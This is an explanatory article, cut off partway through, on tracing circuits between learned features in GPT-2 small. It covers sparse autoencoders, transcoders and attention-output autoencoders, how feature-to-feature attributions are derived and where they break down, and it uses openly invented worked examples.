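# Tracing circuits between learned features in GPT-2 small with transcoders and attention-output autoencoders

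## GPT-2 small, its known circuits, and the dictionaries that replace its parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out which algorithm it has learned. Much of this work on language models has used GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI published in 2019. By 2023 researchers had explained several of its behaviours as circuits, which are small parts of the model's computation that each account for most of one behaviour. Those circuits consisted of attention heads and neurons, the units built into the model's architecture. From 2024 on, several groups instead trained sparse dictionaries, which are wide auxiliary networks with only a few units active at once. They replaced parts of GPT-2 small with these dictionaries and traced how one dictionary unit, or feature, drives another.

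### The model and its residual stream

GPT-2 small has about 120 million parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of just over 50,000. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Each layer has 12 attention heads (144 in total), followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). "Head 9.1" means head 1 of layer 9, and "MLP10" means the MLP of layer 10.

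At every token position the model carries a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as an embedding of the token and its position, and each attention layer and each MLP then adds its own output to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of layer $l$ at token $t$ as

$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{pre}^{(l,t)};\, x_{pre}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

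$$x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $h$ runs over the heads of the layer. Nothing in these equations overwrites the vector. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs so far, and this running sum is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, anyone who wants to know why a later component responded can split the input of that component into one contribution per earlier component. (GPT-2 also rescales the vector before each sublayer. The equations leave this step out, and people who trace circuits usually hold the scale fixed.)

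Only the heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then takes the weighted sum of transformed copies of the tokens' vectors. The head's QK circuit sets the weights, and its OV circuit determines what the head copies. An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and maps the result back to 768 numbers.

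### Why heads and neurons disappoint

A head-level circuit lists attention heads and describes what each passes to the next. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) summarises the best-known one, in which several groups of heads pick out the name that occurs only once in a sentence about two people. A neuron-level account describes the neurons inside an MLP. An earlier study did this for MLP10 to explain how GPT-2 small completes a span of years.

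Polysemanticity, where the same unit responds to several unrelated inputs or performs several unrelated functions, complicates both kinds of account. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that head 10.2 copies digits from earlier in a text and also helps to complete web addresses. A circuit diagram that contains head 10.2 therefore doesn't show which of these functions matters there. Neurons can also be polysemantic. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another family of language models in which some early-layer neurons respond both to one particular compound word and to unrelated word sequences.

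The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features have to overlap with others. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out, because they also appear when feature directions are perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons. On either account, it makes sense to look for features as directions in activation space rather than as single neurons.

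### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find such directions without labels. It approximates an activation vector $x$, for example the residual stream at one token, using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In an invented example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE might use three features on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me", one for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports. People name the features after training, mostly by looking at the passages on which each feature is most active.

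The computation has two steps:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, and its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, determines how strongly the feature fires. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the feature's decoder vector, the direction the feature writes when it fires. The output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. A typical dictionary for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the model.

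Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{SAE}(x) = \lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sum of all feature activations, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The sum is a substitute for the number of active features, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

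The sparsity penalty falls whenever activations get smaller, even if the same features fire, so training settles on activations that are somewhat too weak. A network could also lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to match. Makelov and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder vector at 1. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features on each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) includes GPT-2 small autoencoders of this kind, with 32 active features out of 32,768.

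The GPT-2 small studies commonly call the units of an SAE "features". Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latents", because researchers still have to establish whether these units match anything the model itself uses. Here, "feature" means one unit of a trained dictionary and does not imply such a match.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but a circuit also needs the steps between points, and these are hard to trace through an MLP. If one SAE is placed before an MLP and another after it, the decoder vector of a feature in the second SAE is a dense combination of many neurons. A feature in the first SAE slightly changes the input to all of those neurons, and each neuron transforms that change nonlinearly, by an amount that depends on the rest of the input.

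Researchers can still measure the effect on one prompt by altering the earlier feature and observing the later one. Dunefsky and colleagues want more than this because the result may not hold for other inputs. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a feature after the MLP in one sentence, English surnames might also activate it, and Polish surnames might not activate it in another sentence. Averaging over many prompts does not help much, because the average does not show how much the connection mattered on any particular prompt.

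Their solution is to replace the MLP itself. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE:

$$z_{TC}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z_{TC}(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z_{TC}(x)\rVert_1$$

This loss differs from the SAE loss only in having $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ in place of $x$ as the target. A transcoder is therefore trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE is trained to reproduce its own input.

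The change of target matters for circuits because a transcoder feature spans the MLP's computation, which an SAE leaves untouched. The feature's encoder vector reads from the MLP's input, and its decoder vector writes to the MLP's output. When transcoders replace two MLPs, a feature in the earlier one can directly affect a feature in the later one at the same token by adding to the residual stream, with no neurons on that path. A later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, has features that read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer.

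Other researchers had proposed the idea by early 2024 without exploring it in detail. The drawback is that the transcoder's weights describe the transcoder itself, and what they show holds for GPT-2 small only to the extent that the imitation is good. Shi and colleagues observe that nobody uses a bound on the approximation error to bound the resulting error in the connection strengths.

### Attention output autoencoders

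Tracing circuits through attention layers does not require a transcoder. If the attention weights are held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of earlier residual streams, so one can trace backwards through it directly. Tracing does require a better unit than the head, which an ordinary SAE can provide.

Each attention head in GPT-2 small produces a vector of 64 numbers, the weighted sum over source tokens. The model concatenates the twelve vectors in a layer into one vector of 768 numbers, then multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$ to get what the layer adds to the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues train their SAEs on the concatenated vector, before $W_O$. Because $W_O$ is linear, they expect to find the same features on either side of it. Before $W_O$, however, each number still comes from a known head, so they can split a feature's decoder vector into twelve slices of 64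 and use the norm of each slice to see which heads write the feature. This information is lost after $W_O$, which adds the heads' contributions together.

They also train one SAE for the whole layer instead of one for each of its twelve heads, because several heads may together write a single feature. An SAE trained on one head would then find only part of that feature.

### Measuring a replacement

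Most of this literature describes a trained dictionary with two numbers. The first is L0, the average number of features active on a token. When L0 is low, a person has few features to examine when explaining a token.

The other number concerns accuracy. Squared error alone is a poor guide here, because an error can be small and still fall on something that the model needs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives an example from GPT-2 small, where autoencoders at the last layers can have lower normalised error than those at earlier layers and yet do more harm to the predictions. Researchers therefore splice the dictionary in: they run the model with the true activation replaced by its reconstruction and record how much worse the next-token predictions become. The measure is cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions. Kissane and colleagues report the result as loss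 recovered,

$$1 - \frac{L_{spliced} - L_{intact}}{L_{zero} - L_{intact}}$$

where $L_{zero}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.3, zeroing one attention layer raises it to 4.3, and splicing in the SAE instead raises it to 3.5. The SAE avoids 0.8 of the 1.0 increase caused by zeroing the layer, so loss recovered is 80%.

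Ablation means replacing an activation to see what depends on it, and replacing it with zeros is severe. A layer's output may contain a constant part that later layers rely on whatever the text, and zeroing removes it along with the token-specific part. Mean ablation keeps the constant part by substituting the average activation over a dataset. If mean ablation in the example raises the loss only to 3.8, the same SAE with the same spliced loss of 3.5 recovers 0.3 out of 0.5, or 60%. Percentages with different baselines are not comparable, as Shi and colleagues warn, and the GPT-2 small studies use different baselines. Kissane and colleagues use zeros for consistency with earlier work, but say that this baseline may be too harsh. Makelov and colleagues use the mean. Dunefsky and colleagues report the loss itself, alongside the losses of the intact and mean-ablated models.

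The score also depends on where the dictionary sits, because zeroing the entire residual stream ruins the model. If zeroing it raised the loss from 3.3 to 10.3, a residual-stream SAE that raised the loss to 4.0 would score 90%, even though it would increase the loss by more than three times as much as the attention SAE that scored 80%. Kissane and colleagues recommend recording the raw losses for this reason, and checking them is also useful when reading such tables.

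### The dictionaries that people trained

The attention SAEs began with a two-week project on a smaller model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, four of the five researchers who later did the GPT-2 small work trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on the second attention layer of a two-layer model. On average, about 12 features were active per token, and the dictionary recovered about 87% of the loss relative to zero ablation. About 24% of the features were dead (they never fired). The researchers looked at the first 50 features and judged 82% of the live ones interpretable. This is encouraging, but it rests on a small sample and their own judgement.

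They examined a few features much more closely. One fires when a token that came just before "board" earlier in the text appears again, making "board" likely to come next. This is an example of induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence the way it went the first time. A single head accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. When the researchers removed the feature, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from positions where "board" was the correct next token. Strong activations matched the description well, but weak ones often did not. The correlation between the feature and a simple test for the pattern was only 0.50, which the researchers thought was partly because the test missed looser cases of repetition.

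Another feature, active in questions that begin with "Which", drew on several heads, so training one SAE per head would have split it up. The project also found 586 more features that behaved like the "board" feature, each for its own token. If a model has such a feature for every token in its vocabulary, a dictionary needs about 50,000 entries for these features alone.

Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on each of GPT-2 small's twelve attention layers, using a public collection of web text. The dictionaries have 24,576 features each, except at layers 5 and 7, where they have 49,152. The weights are public, and anyone can browse the features on the website Neuronpedia. Joseph Bloom, a co-author of that work, trained SAEs on the residual stream at twelve points in the model, again with 24,576 features each. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes Bloom's set as the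 de facto reference release for GPT-2 small. Dunefsky and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the twelve MLPs. A run took around half an hour on a GPU, which partly explains why so much of this research kept using a 2019 model.

All of these dictionaries reconstruct activations with some error, and none of them explains how the heads compute their attention weights. The circuits later traced with them therefore raise the questions of what researchers learned about GPT-2 small from features that they had not learned from heads and neurons, and how much of the model's behaviour remained unexplained.

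## How a connection between two features is computed

To draw a circuit of features, researchers need to compute, for each connection, how much of the later feature's activation comes from the earlier feature. When transcoders replace the MLPs, this contribution is the earlier feature's activation on the prompt multiplied by a factor that depends only on the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues derive this product from the fact that the residual stream is a sum.

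### Two transcoder features at the same token

Take feature $i'$ of the transcoder at layer $l'$, on token $t$. Its activation is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(f_{enc}^{(l',i')} \cdot x_{mid}^{(l',t)} + b_{enc}^{(l',i')}\right)$$

where $f_{enc}^{(l',i')}$ is its encoder vector. Suppose that the feature is active. The ReLU then changes nothing, and apart from the constant bias the activation depends only on the dot product. The vector $x_{mid}^{(l',t)}$ is the sum of the embedding, the outputs of all earlier MLPs, and the outputs of all heads up to and including layer $l'$. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so every earlier component has its own share. The share of the MLP at layer $l$ is

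$$f_{enc}^{(l',i')} \cdot \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

That is one number for a whole MLP. To split it further, Dunefsky and colleagues substitute the transcoder for the MLP. The transcoder's output is a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, so (leaving out a constant)

$$f_{enc}^{(l',i')} \cdot \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right) \approx \sum_i z_{TC}^{(l,i)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)\left(f_{dec}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{enc}^{(l',i')}\right)$$

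Each term belongs to one earlier feature. The attribution of feature $i$ to feature $i'$ on token $t$ is therefore

$$\underbrace{z_{TC}^{(l,i)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)}_{\text{varies with the prompt}}\;\underbrace{\left(f_{dec}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{enc}^{(l',i')}\right)}_{\text{the same for every prompt}}$$

The second factor compares the direction that the earlier feature writes with the direction that the later feature reads. Anyone with the two trained transcoders can compute it without running GPT-2, so Dunefsky and colleagues call it input-invariant. Whenever the earlier feature fires, it pushes the later one up if this factor is positive and down if it is negative. The transcoder's error enters only through the approximation sign.

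### Why the original MLP gives no such number

Now suppose that someone keeps the original MLP and puts one SAE before it and another after it. The usual way to attribute the later SAE feature to the earlier one is to multiply the earlier activation $z$ by the gradient of the later activation $z'$ with respect to it. Write the MLP, without its biases, as $W_{out}\,\varphi(W_{in}x)$, where $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function applied to each neuron. Let $d$ be the decoder vector of the earlier feature and $e$ the encoder vector of the later one. For an active later feature, the chain rule gives

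$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\sum_{n=1}^{3072} \left(e \cdot w_{out}^{n}\right)\,\varphi'\left(w_{in}^{n}\cdot x\right)\,\left(w_{in}^{n}\cdot d\right)$$

Here $w_{in}^{n}$ and $w_{out}^{n}$ are the vectors that neuron $n$ reads and writes. The outer two brackets contain only weights. The middle term is the slope of the nonlinear function at the neuron's current input, so it depends on everything else in the residual stream. In GPT-2 the slope is close to 0 for strongly negative inputs and close to 1 for strongly positive ones. A neuron can therefore transmit a change on one prompt and block it on another.

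A hypothetical example with two neurons shows why a single number may not describe the connection between two features. Suppose the weights along the route through the first neuron multiply to +2, and those along the route through the second multiply to −2. The earlier feature then excites the later one with strength 2 on a prompt where only the first neuron is in its sloped region, and inhibits it with the same strength on a prompt where only the second is.

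A transcoder is nonlinear too, but its nonlinear units are the nodes of the circuit. The path from the output of one hidden unit to the input of the next therefore involves only addition, and the weight of the connection is the same for every prompt. For the MLP's own neurons, the dot product of $w_{out}^{n}$ at one layer with $w_{in}^{m}$ at a later layer is also the same for every prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic that builds on this method, that the same analysis works on plain neurons. Input-invariance is thus an advantage of transcoders over SAEs placed around an MLP. Any advantage over neurons has to come from having fewer active units per token, or units that people understand better.

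### Through an attention head

The product above covers only features at the same token. A feature at an earlier token $s$ can reach token $t$ only through attention. The output of head $h$ at layer $l$ is a sum over source tokens,

$$\sum_{s} A^{(l,h)}_{t,s}\; W_{OV}^{(l,h)}\, x_{pre}^{(l,s)}$$

where $A^{(l,h)}_{t,s}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $s$, and the matrix $W_{OV}^{(l,h)}$ is the head's OV circuit. Taking the dot product with the later feature's encoder vector, and moving the matrix to the other side, gives the contribution of one source token through one head:

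$$A^{(l,h)}_{t,s}\left(\left(W_{OV}^{(l,h)}\right)^{T} f_{enc}^{(l',i')}\right)\cdot x_{pre}^{(l,s)}$$

The expression in the outer brackets is a new vector, and it is the later feature's encoder vector pulled back through the head. It describes what the residual stream at the source token would have to contain for the head to carry something that excites the later feature. Since it works like an encoder vector, everything in the previous derivation applies to it. In particular, the attribution of an earlier transcoder feature $i$, at layer $k$ and token $s$, is

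$$z_{TC}^{(k,i)}\left(x_{mid}^{(k,s)}\right)\; A^{(l,h)}_{t,s}\;\left(f_{dec}^{(k,i)}\right)^{T}\left(W_{OV}^{(l,h)}\right)^{T} f_{enc}^{(l',i')}$$

There are now two factors that change with the prompt, the activation and the attention weight, and one that does not.

The earlier feature might also alter $A$, since the head computes its attention weights from the same residual streams. That influence is highly nonlinear, and Dunefsky and colleagues follow the standard practice of treating the attention weights observed on the prompt as fixed. Their attributions therefore explain what a head carried from a token without explaining why it attended to that token.

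### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers instead of 768, and the prompt were "the muddy river bank". All the numbers and features here are made up, and all normalisation scales equal 1.

Feature C, in the transcoder of layer 6, fires on "bank" in the sense of a river's edge. Its encoder vector is (0.3, 1, 0) and its bias is −3. Two features in the layer 0 transcoder matter:

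| Feature | Token | Activation | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the word "bank" | bank | 5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| R, the word "river" | river | 6 | (0, 0, 1) |

B is at the same token as C. The dot product of B's decoder vector with C's encoder vector is 0.3, so B's attribution is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

R is at another token, so its contribution to C must pass through an attention head. Suppose a head in layer 3 attends from "bank" to "river" with weight 0.5, and its OV matrix multiplies the third entry of its input by 0.9 and writes the result to the second entry of its output. Pulling C's encoder vector back through this matrix gives (0, 0, 0.9). The dot product of this vector with R's decoder vector is 0.9, so R's attribution is 6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.7.

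If nothing else contributes, the input to C's ReLU is 1.5 + 2.7 − 3 = 1.2, so C fires with strength 1.2. With only one of the two features active, the input would be negative and C would not fire.

Tracing one step further back shows why R fired. With the attention weight included, the pulled-back vector is (0, 0, 0.45), and its dot product with R's decoder vector is 0.45, so each unit of R's activation contributes 0.45 to C. If the embedding of "river" gives R an input of 6.5 and R's bias is −0.5, then the embedding contributes 0.45 × 6.5 = 2.925 to C and the bias contributes −0.225. These sum to 2.7, the figure already found for R.

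This agreement is general. At each node, Dunefsky and colleagues define a new vector $f$ whose dot product with the node's input equals the node's attribution (apart from constants such as biases). For a head, the new vector is the attention weight times the old vector pulled back through the OV matrix. For an active transcoder feature, it is

$$f = \left(f' \cdot f_{dec}^{(l,i)}\right) f_{enc}^{(l,i)}$$

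where $f'$ is the vector from the step before. The input is again a sum over still earlier components, so the attribution splits again, down to the embeddings and biases. The procedure resembles backpropagation, and the result is in fact activation times gradient, the same attribution as for the two SAEs around an MLP, computed now on a network in which the gradients between nodes no longer pass through neurons.

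### De-embeddings

At the bottom of every path is a token of text. If $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings, then

$$W_E^{T} f_{enc}^{(l,i)}$$

is a list of some 50,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each says how much that token's embedding would directly add to the feature's activation. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list the feature's de-embedding. For one feature in the layer 0 transcoder, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are endings of Eastern European surnames, mostly Polish ones, and a reader can guess the feature's role from them without seeing a single passage on which it fires.

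De-embeddings are most useful at layer 0, where the model has brought in almost no context and many features respond to a single token. In later layers, many components have also added to the residual stream, so the raw embedding is only one part of it. For a later feature, Dunefsky and colleagues therefore usually rank the layer 0 features by their input-invariant weights to that feature, then read the de-embeddings of the top ones.

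The detour can include a head. For MLP10 features that respond to years, they wanted to know which two-digit numbers, seen through head 9.1, would excite each feature. The weight from layer 0 feature $i$ to layer 10 feature $j$ along this route is

$$\left(f_{dec}^{(0,i)}\right)^{T}\left(W_{OV}^{(9,1)}\right)^{T} f_{enc}^{(10,j)}$$

For each MLP10 feature, the method takes the ten layer 0 features with the largest weights, multiplies each one's de-embedding by its weight, and adds the results. This gives every two-digit number a score for that MLP10 feature without running a prompt. The scores depend on the choice to use only ten of 24,576 features to represent the whole layer.

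### The path search

On a real prompt, there are far too many paths from the text to a late feature to list them all, so Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search. It has two settings, the number of rounds $L$ and the number of paths to keep, $N$.

1. Run the model once on the prompt and store all activations. Start with a single path that contains only the target feature.
2. For each path kept so far, compute the attribution of every possible next step back: every earlier transcoder feature at the same token, every earlier head combined with every source token, and the token's own embedding.
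3. Keep the $N$ largest extensions of each path, and from all of these the $N$ largest overall.
4. Add the survivors to the output and repeat from step 2, for $L$ rounds in total.

A second algorithm merges the paths into one graph. If a feature reaches the target by two routes, the algorithm adds its attributions along both. Many paths from the search share a beginning, so the algorithm records which beginnings it has already counted to avoid counting them twice. In the invented example, the search might return both the path from C to B and the longer path from C through B to the embedding of "bank". Both paths start with the same link, and the algorithm counts its contribution of 1.5 only once.

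If the transcoders were perfect and the graph included every path, each node's attribution would equal the sum of its incoming connections. In practice, the sum is too low or too high. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest adding error nodes to account for the difference, as earlier work on SAE circuits did.

The greedy search can miss features that affect the target. It ranks attributions by signed value rather than magnitude, so it drops strongly negative ones, which come from features that suppress the target. It can also abandon a node too early, because a head's contribution from one source token may be close to zero when a large positive and a large negative feature cancel there. The search would then never expand that node to find the two features.

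Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the connections among all active features on a prompt first, then prune nodes according to their total influence on the model's output. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Their dictionaries are cross-layer transcoders, but the attribution has the same form, multiplying the earlier feature's activation by its decoder vector, a matrix for everything in between, and the later feature's encoder vector. The matrix adds up all routes through attention heads and the residual stream, so one connection can combine several paths that Dunefsky and colleagues would list separately. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a software library run on GPT-2 among other models, uses the same decoder–matrix–encoder expression, still with frozen attention weights.

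### Attributing attention features

Transcoders learn features for MLP layers. For features of an attention output SAE, researchers also want to know which heads contribute to each feature and which tokens the information comes from. Kissane and colleagues study this with one method that uses only weights and two that use activations.

The method that uses only weights compares the norms of the twelve slices of a feature's decoder vector. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, that head's share is

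$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert_2}$$

A feature that one head writes alone has a share of 1 for that head, and a feature spread evenly over the layer has a share of about 0.08 for each head. Real features can be closer to an even spread. For a layer 2 feature that fires on words after the name "Dave", the largest share is 0.18, and two other heads have 0.17 and 0.14. Kissane and colleagues describe the measure as an imperfect proxy. The length of a slice measures how much of the feature's direction lies in a head's part of the vector, but not how much the head contributed on a given input.

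Direct feature attribution (DFA) answers that. The feature's encoder vector $w_i$ splits into slices in the same way, and before the ReLU, leaving out biases, the activation is a plain sum:

$$f_i^{pre} = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_{i,j}\cdot z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the output of head $j$ at the current token, before the output matrix. Each term is one head's contribution, which is DFA by head. Since $z_j$ is itself a weighted sum over source tokens of the head's value vectors $v_j(s)$, the terms can be regrouped by token. With attention weight $A^{j}_{t,s}$, the contribution of source token $s$ is

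$$\sum_{j=1}^{12} A^{j}_{t,s}\; w_{i,j}\cdot v_j(s)$$

This formula gives direct feature attribution (DFA) by source token. Like the formula for a transcoder feature behind a head, it multiplies an attention weight by the dot product of a reading direction and a vector at the source token. An autoencoder feature reads before the head's output matrix, so it needs only the value vectors, whereas a transcoder feature reads after that matrix and needs the whole OV circuit.

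Recursive DFA repeats the step. It starts from an attention feature that is active at some token and proceeds as follows:

1. Split the feature's activation by source token, and choose a source.
2. Split the contribution of that source into features of the residual stream there, using the residual-stream SAEs that Bloom trained, plus an error term.
3. Choose one of these residual features and split its activation by upstream component: embedding, position, each earlier attention layer and each earlier MLP.
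4. If the component is an attention layer, split its output into that layer's SAE features, choose one, treat the source token as the new destination, and start again.

Kissane and colleagues' first example uses the prompt "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". A layer 3 attention feature that is active on "She" draws on the token "anda", the second half of "Amanda". The residual stream at that token contributes through two features. One is for names that end in "anda", and the other is for "Amanda" itself and also raises the scores of surnames.

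Their longer example traces the top attention feature of layer 10 at the last token of the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The source tokens "is" (0.52) and "friend" (0.31) contribute most, while "Dave" contributes only 0.11. At "is", they follow one residual feature back to the attention output of layer 2, where they find the "Dave" feature mentioned above. The information about the name had moved to "is" in an early layer, and the layer 10 head read it from there. A map of which tokens the layer 10 head attends to would not have shown this earlier step.

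The same example has two weaknesses. First, the error term of the residual-stream SAE accounts for 0.13 of the 0.52 from "is", almost twice as much as any single feature. Second, MLP5 contributed the most to the traced residual feature, 3.14 compared with 2.61 from the attention output of layer 2. The 2024 tool cannot trace MLP5's contribution further back, because an MLP's nonlinear function prevents the linear split, so it traces only from one attention layer to another.

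Transcoders remove this obstacle. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, another study of GPT-2 small, combines SAEs with transcoders to make the graph linear through both the OV circuits and the MLPs, then searches it with hierarchical attribution. Ameisen and colleagues state the limit of this linearity more carefully. Only the input to each feature's activation function is linear in the earlier features, and the function itself still determines whether the feature fires.

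### How far "input-invariant" holds

The dot product of two fixed vectors is the same for every prompt, but the connection it describes may not be, for several reasons.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm to rescale the residual stream before every sublayer, and a transcoder's encoder reads the rescaled vector. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the rescaling as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after LayerNorm, and they cite earlier theoretical and experimental support for this approach. But the constant differs between tokens and between prompts. If the residual stream vector is twice as long on one prompt as on another, the same activation and weight produce half the effect.

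All direct contributions to one feature at one token pass through the same LayerNorm, so its scale does not change their order. A path through a head also passes through the LayerNorm at the source token, so comparisons between sources depend on the scales. The scale can also affect whether a feature fires, because it changes the contributions but not the bias. In the invented example, a stream twice as long would reduce B and R's joint contribution from 4.2 to 2.1, below the 3 that C needs to fire.

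With the scale fixed, attributions divide up a feature's observed activation exactly. They only approximate how that activation would change if an earlier feature were removed, because removing it would also change the length of the residual stream vector, and therefore the scale. The approximation is good when the earlier feature is a small part of the residual stream.

Attention is a larger source of variation. In a path through a head, the invariant part describes what the OV circuit would do if the head attended to that token. If the head in the example gave "river" an attention weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, R's attribution would drop from 2.7 to 1.08, and C would not fire, even though both earlier features fired as strongly as before. If the head gives the token no attention, the connection has no effect on that prompt, however large the value computed from the model's weights.

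The later feature's threshold has a similar effect on direct connections. In "savings bank", B would still add 1.5 to C's input, but without the contribution from "river" the total would be negative and C's activation would be zero. So a positive weight alone shows that B increases C's input, by an amount that depends on how active B is, but not that C fires whenever B does.

The most serious objection is that a large weight may connect two features that never fire on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call such weights interference. They arise because all features read from and write to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so some encoder and decoder vectors overlap by accident. In GPT-2 small, two transcoders with 24,576 features each have about 600 million pairs between them. If the vectors pointed in random directions in the 768-dimensional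 residual stream, a typical pair would have a cosine of roughly 0.04 in magnitude, but the highest of any one feature's 24,576 cosines would be about 0.14. Trained vectors are not random, so these figures are not estimates of the real weights, but they suggest that a list of a feature's strongest connections can contain entries that arose by chance.

Ameisen and colleagues found such lists in an 18-layer model with millions of features. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest weights connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. The simpler of the two remedies they tried was to look only at features that fire in a narrow domain. For two-digit addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they kept the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense.

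The other remedy weights each connection by how often its two ends fire together. If $V_{ij}$ is the input-invariant weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, the expected residual attribution is

$$V^{ERA}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\right]V_{ij}$$

The average runs over a large collection of text, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 when the later feature is active and 0 otherwise. A pair that never fires together scores zero. Because weak activations are often polysemantic, Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to strong activations of the later feature, the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

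$$V^{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[a_j a_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[a_j\right]}\,V_{ij}$$

Sorting the game feature's connections by this measure made them much easier to interpret. The list kept a second game-name feature and one for Ultimate frisbee, both of which had been near the top of the original list, and many unrelated features dropped out.

Besides removing accidental connections, the measure can rank a small weight above a large one. In another invented example, a weight of 0.05 from a feature whose weighted average activation is 20 scores 1.0, more than a weight of 0.9 from a feature whose average is 1. Ameisen and colleagues observed many extremely small weights with high scores, and concluded that the measure relies heavily on which features fire together. They also report that it handles inhibition badly. A feature that reliably suppresses another will hardly ever be active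 at the same time, so its negative weight scores close to zero.

Both remedies also lose the original number's main attraction, which was that it could be computed without data. The ranking then depends on the texts used for the average, and a connection that plays no role in those texts looks the same as an accidental one, even if it would matter in another kind of text.

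## Nine features identified without reading the text that activates them

One way to test attributions and input-invariant weights is to see whether someone can use them to work out what an unfamiliar feature does. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this in what they call blind case studies of nine randomly chosen features from their layer 8 transcoder for GPT-2 small. For each feature, they traced circuits, guessed what makes it fire, and only then read the text that activates it.

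### The rules and the reason for them

Dunefsky and colleagues think a circuit-finding method can look better than it is when researchers read the activating passages first, as they normally do. Researchers who have already formed a view of a feature may look only for circuits that fit it, and miss circuits that show something else about the feature. And if a faulty method produces an explanation that the passages do not support, they may ignore the explanation instead of counting it against the method.

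Under the paper's rules, a researcher may not see the tokens of any prompt and refers to prompts and tokens only by number. The researcher may still run the model on a prompt and use the resulting activations and circuits, along with anything that depends only on the weights, such as a de-embedding.

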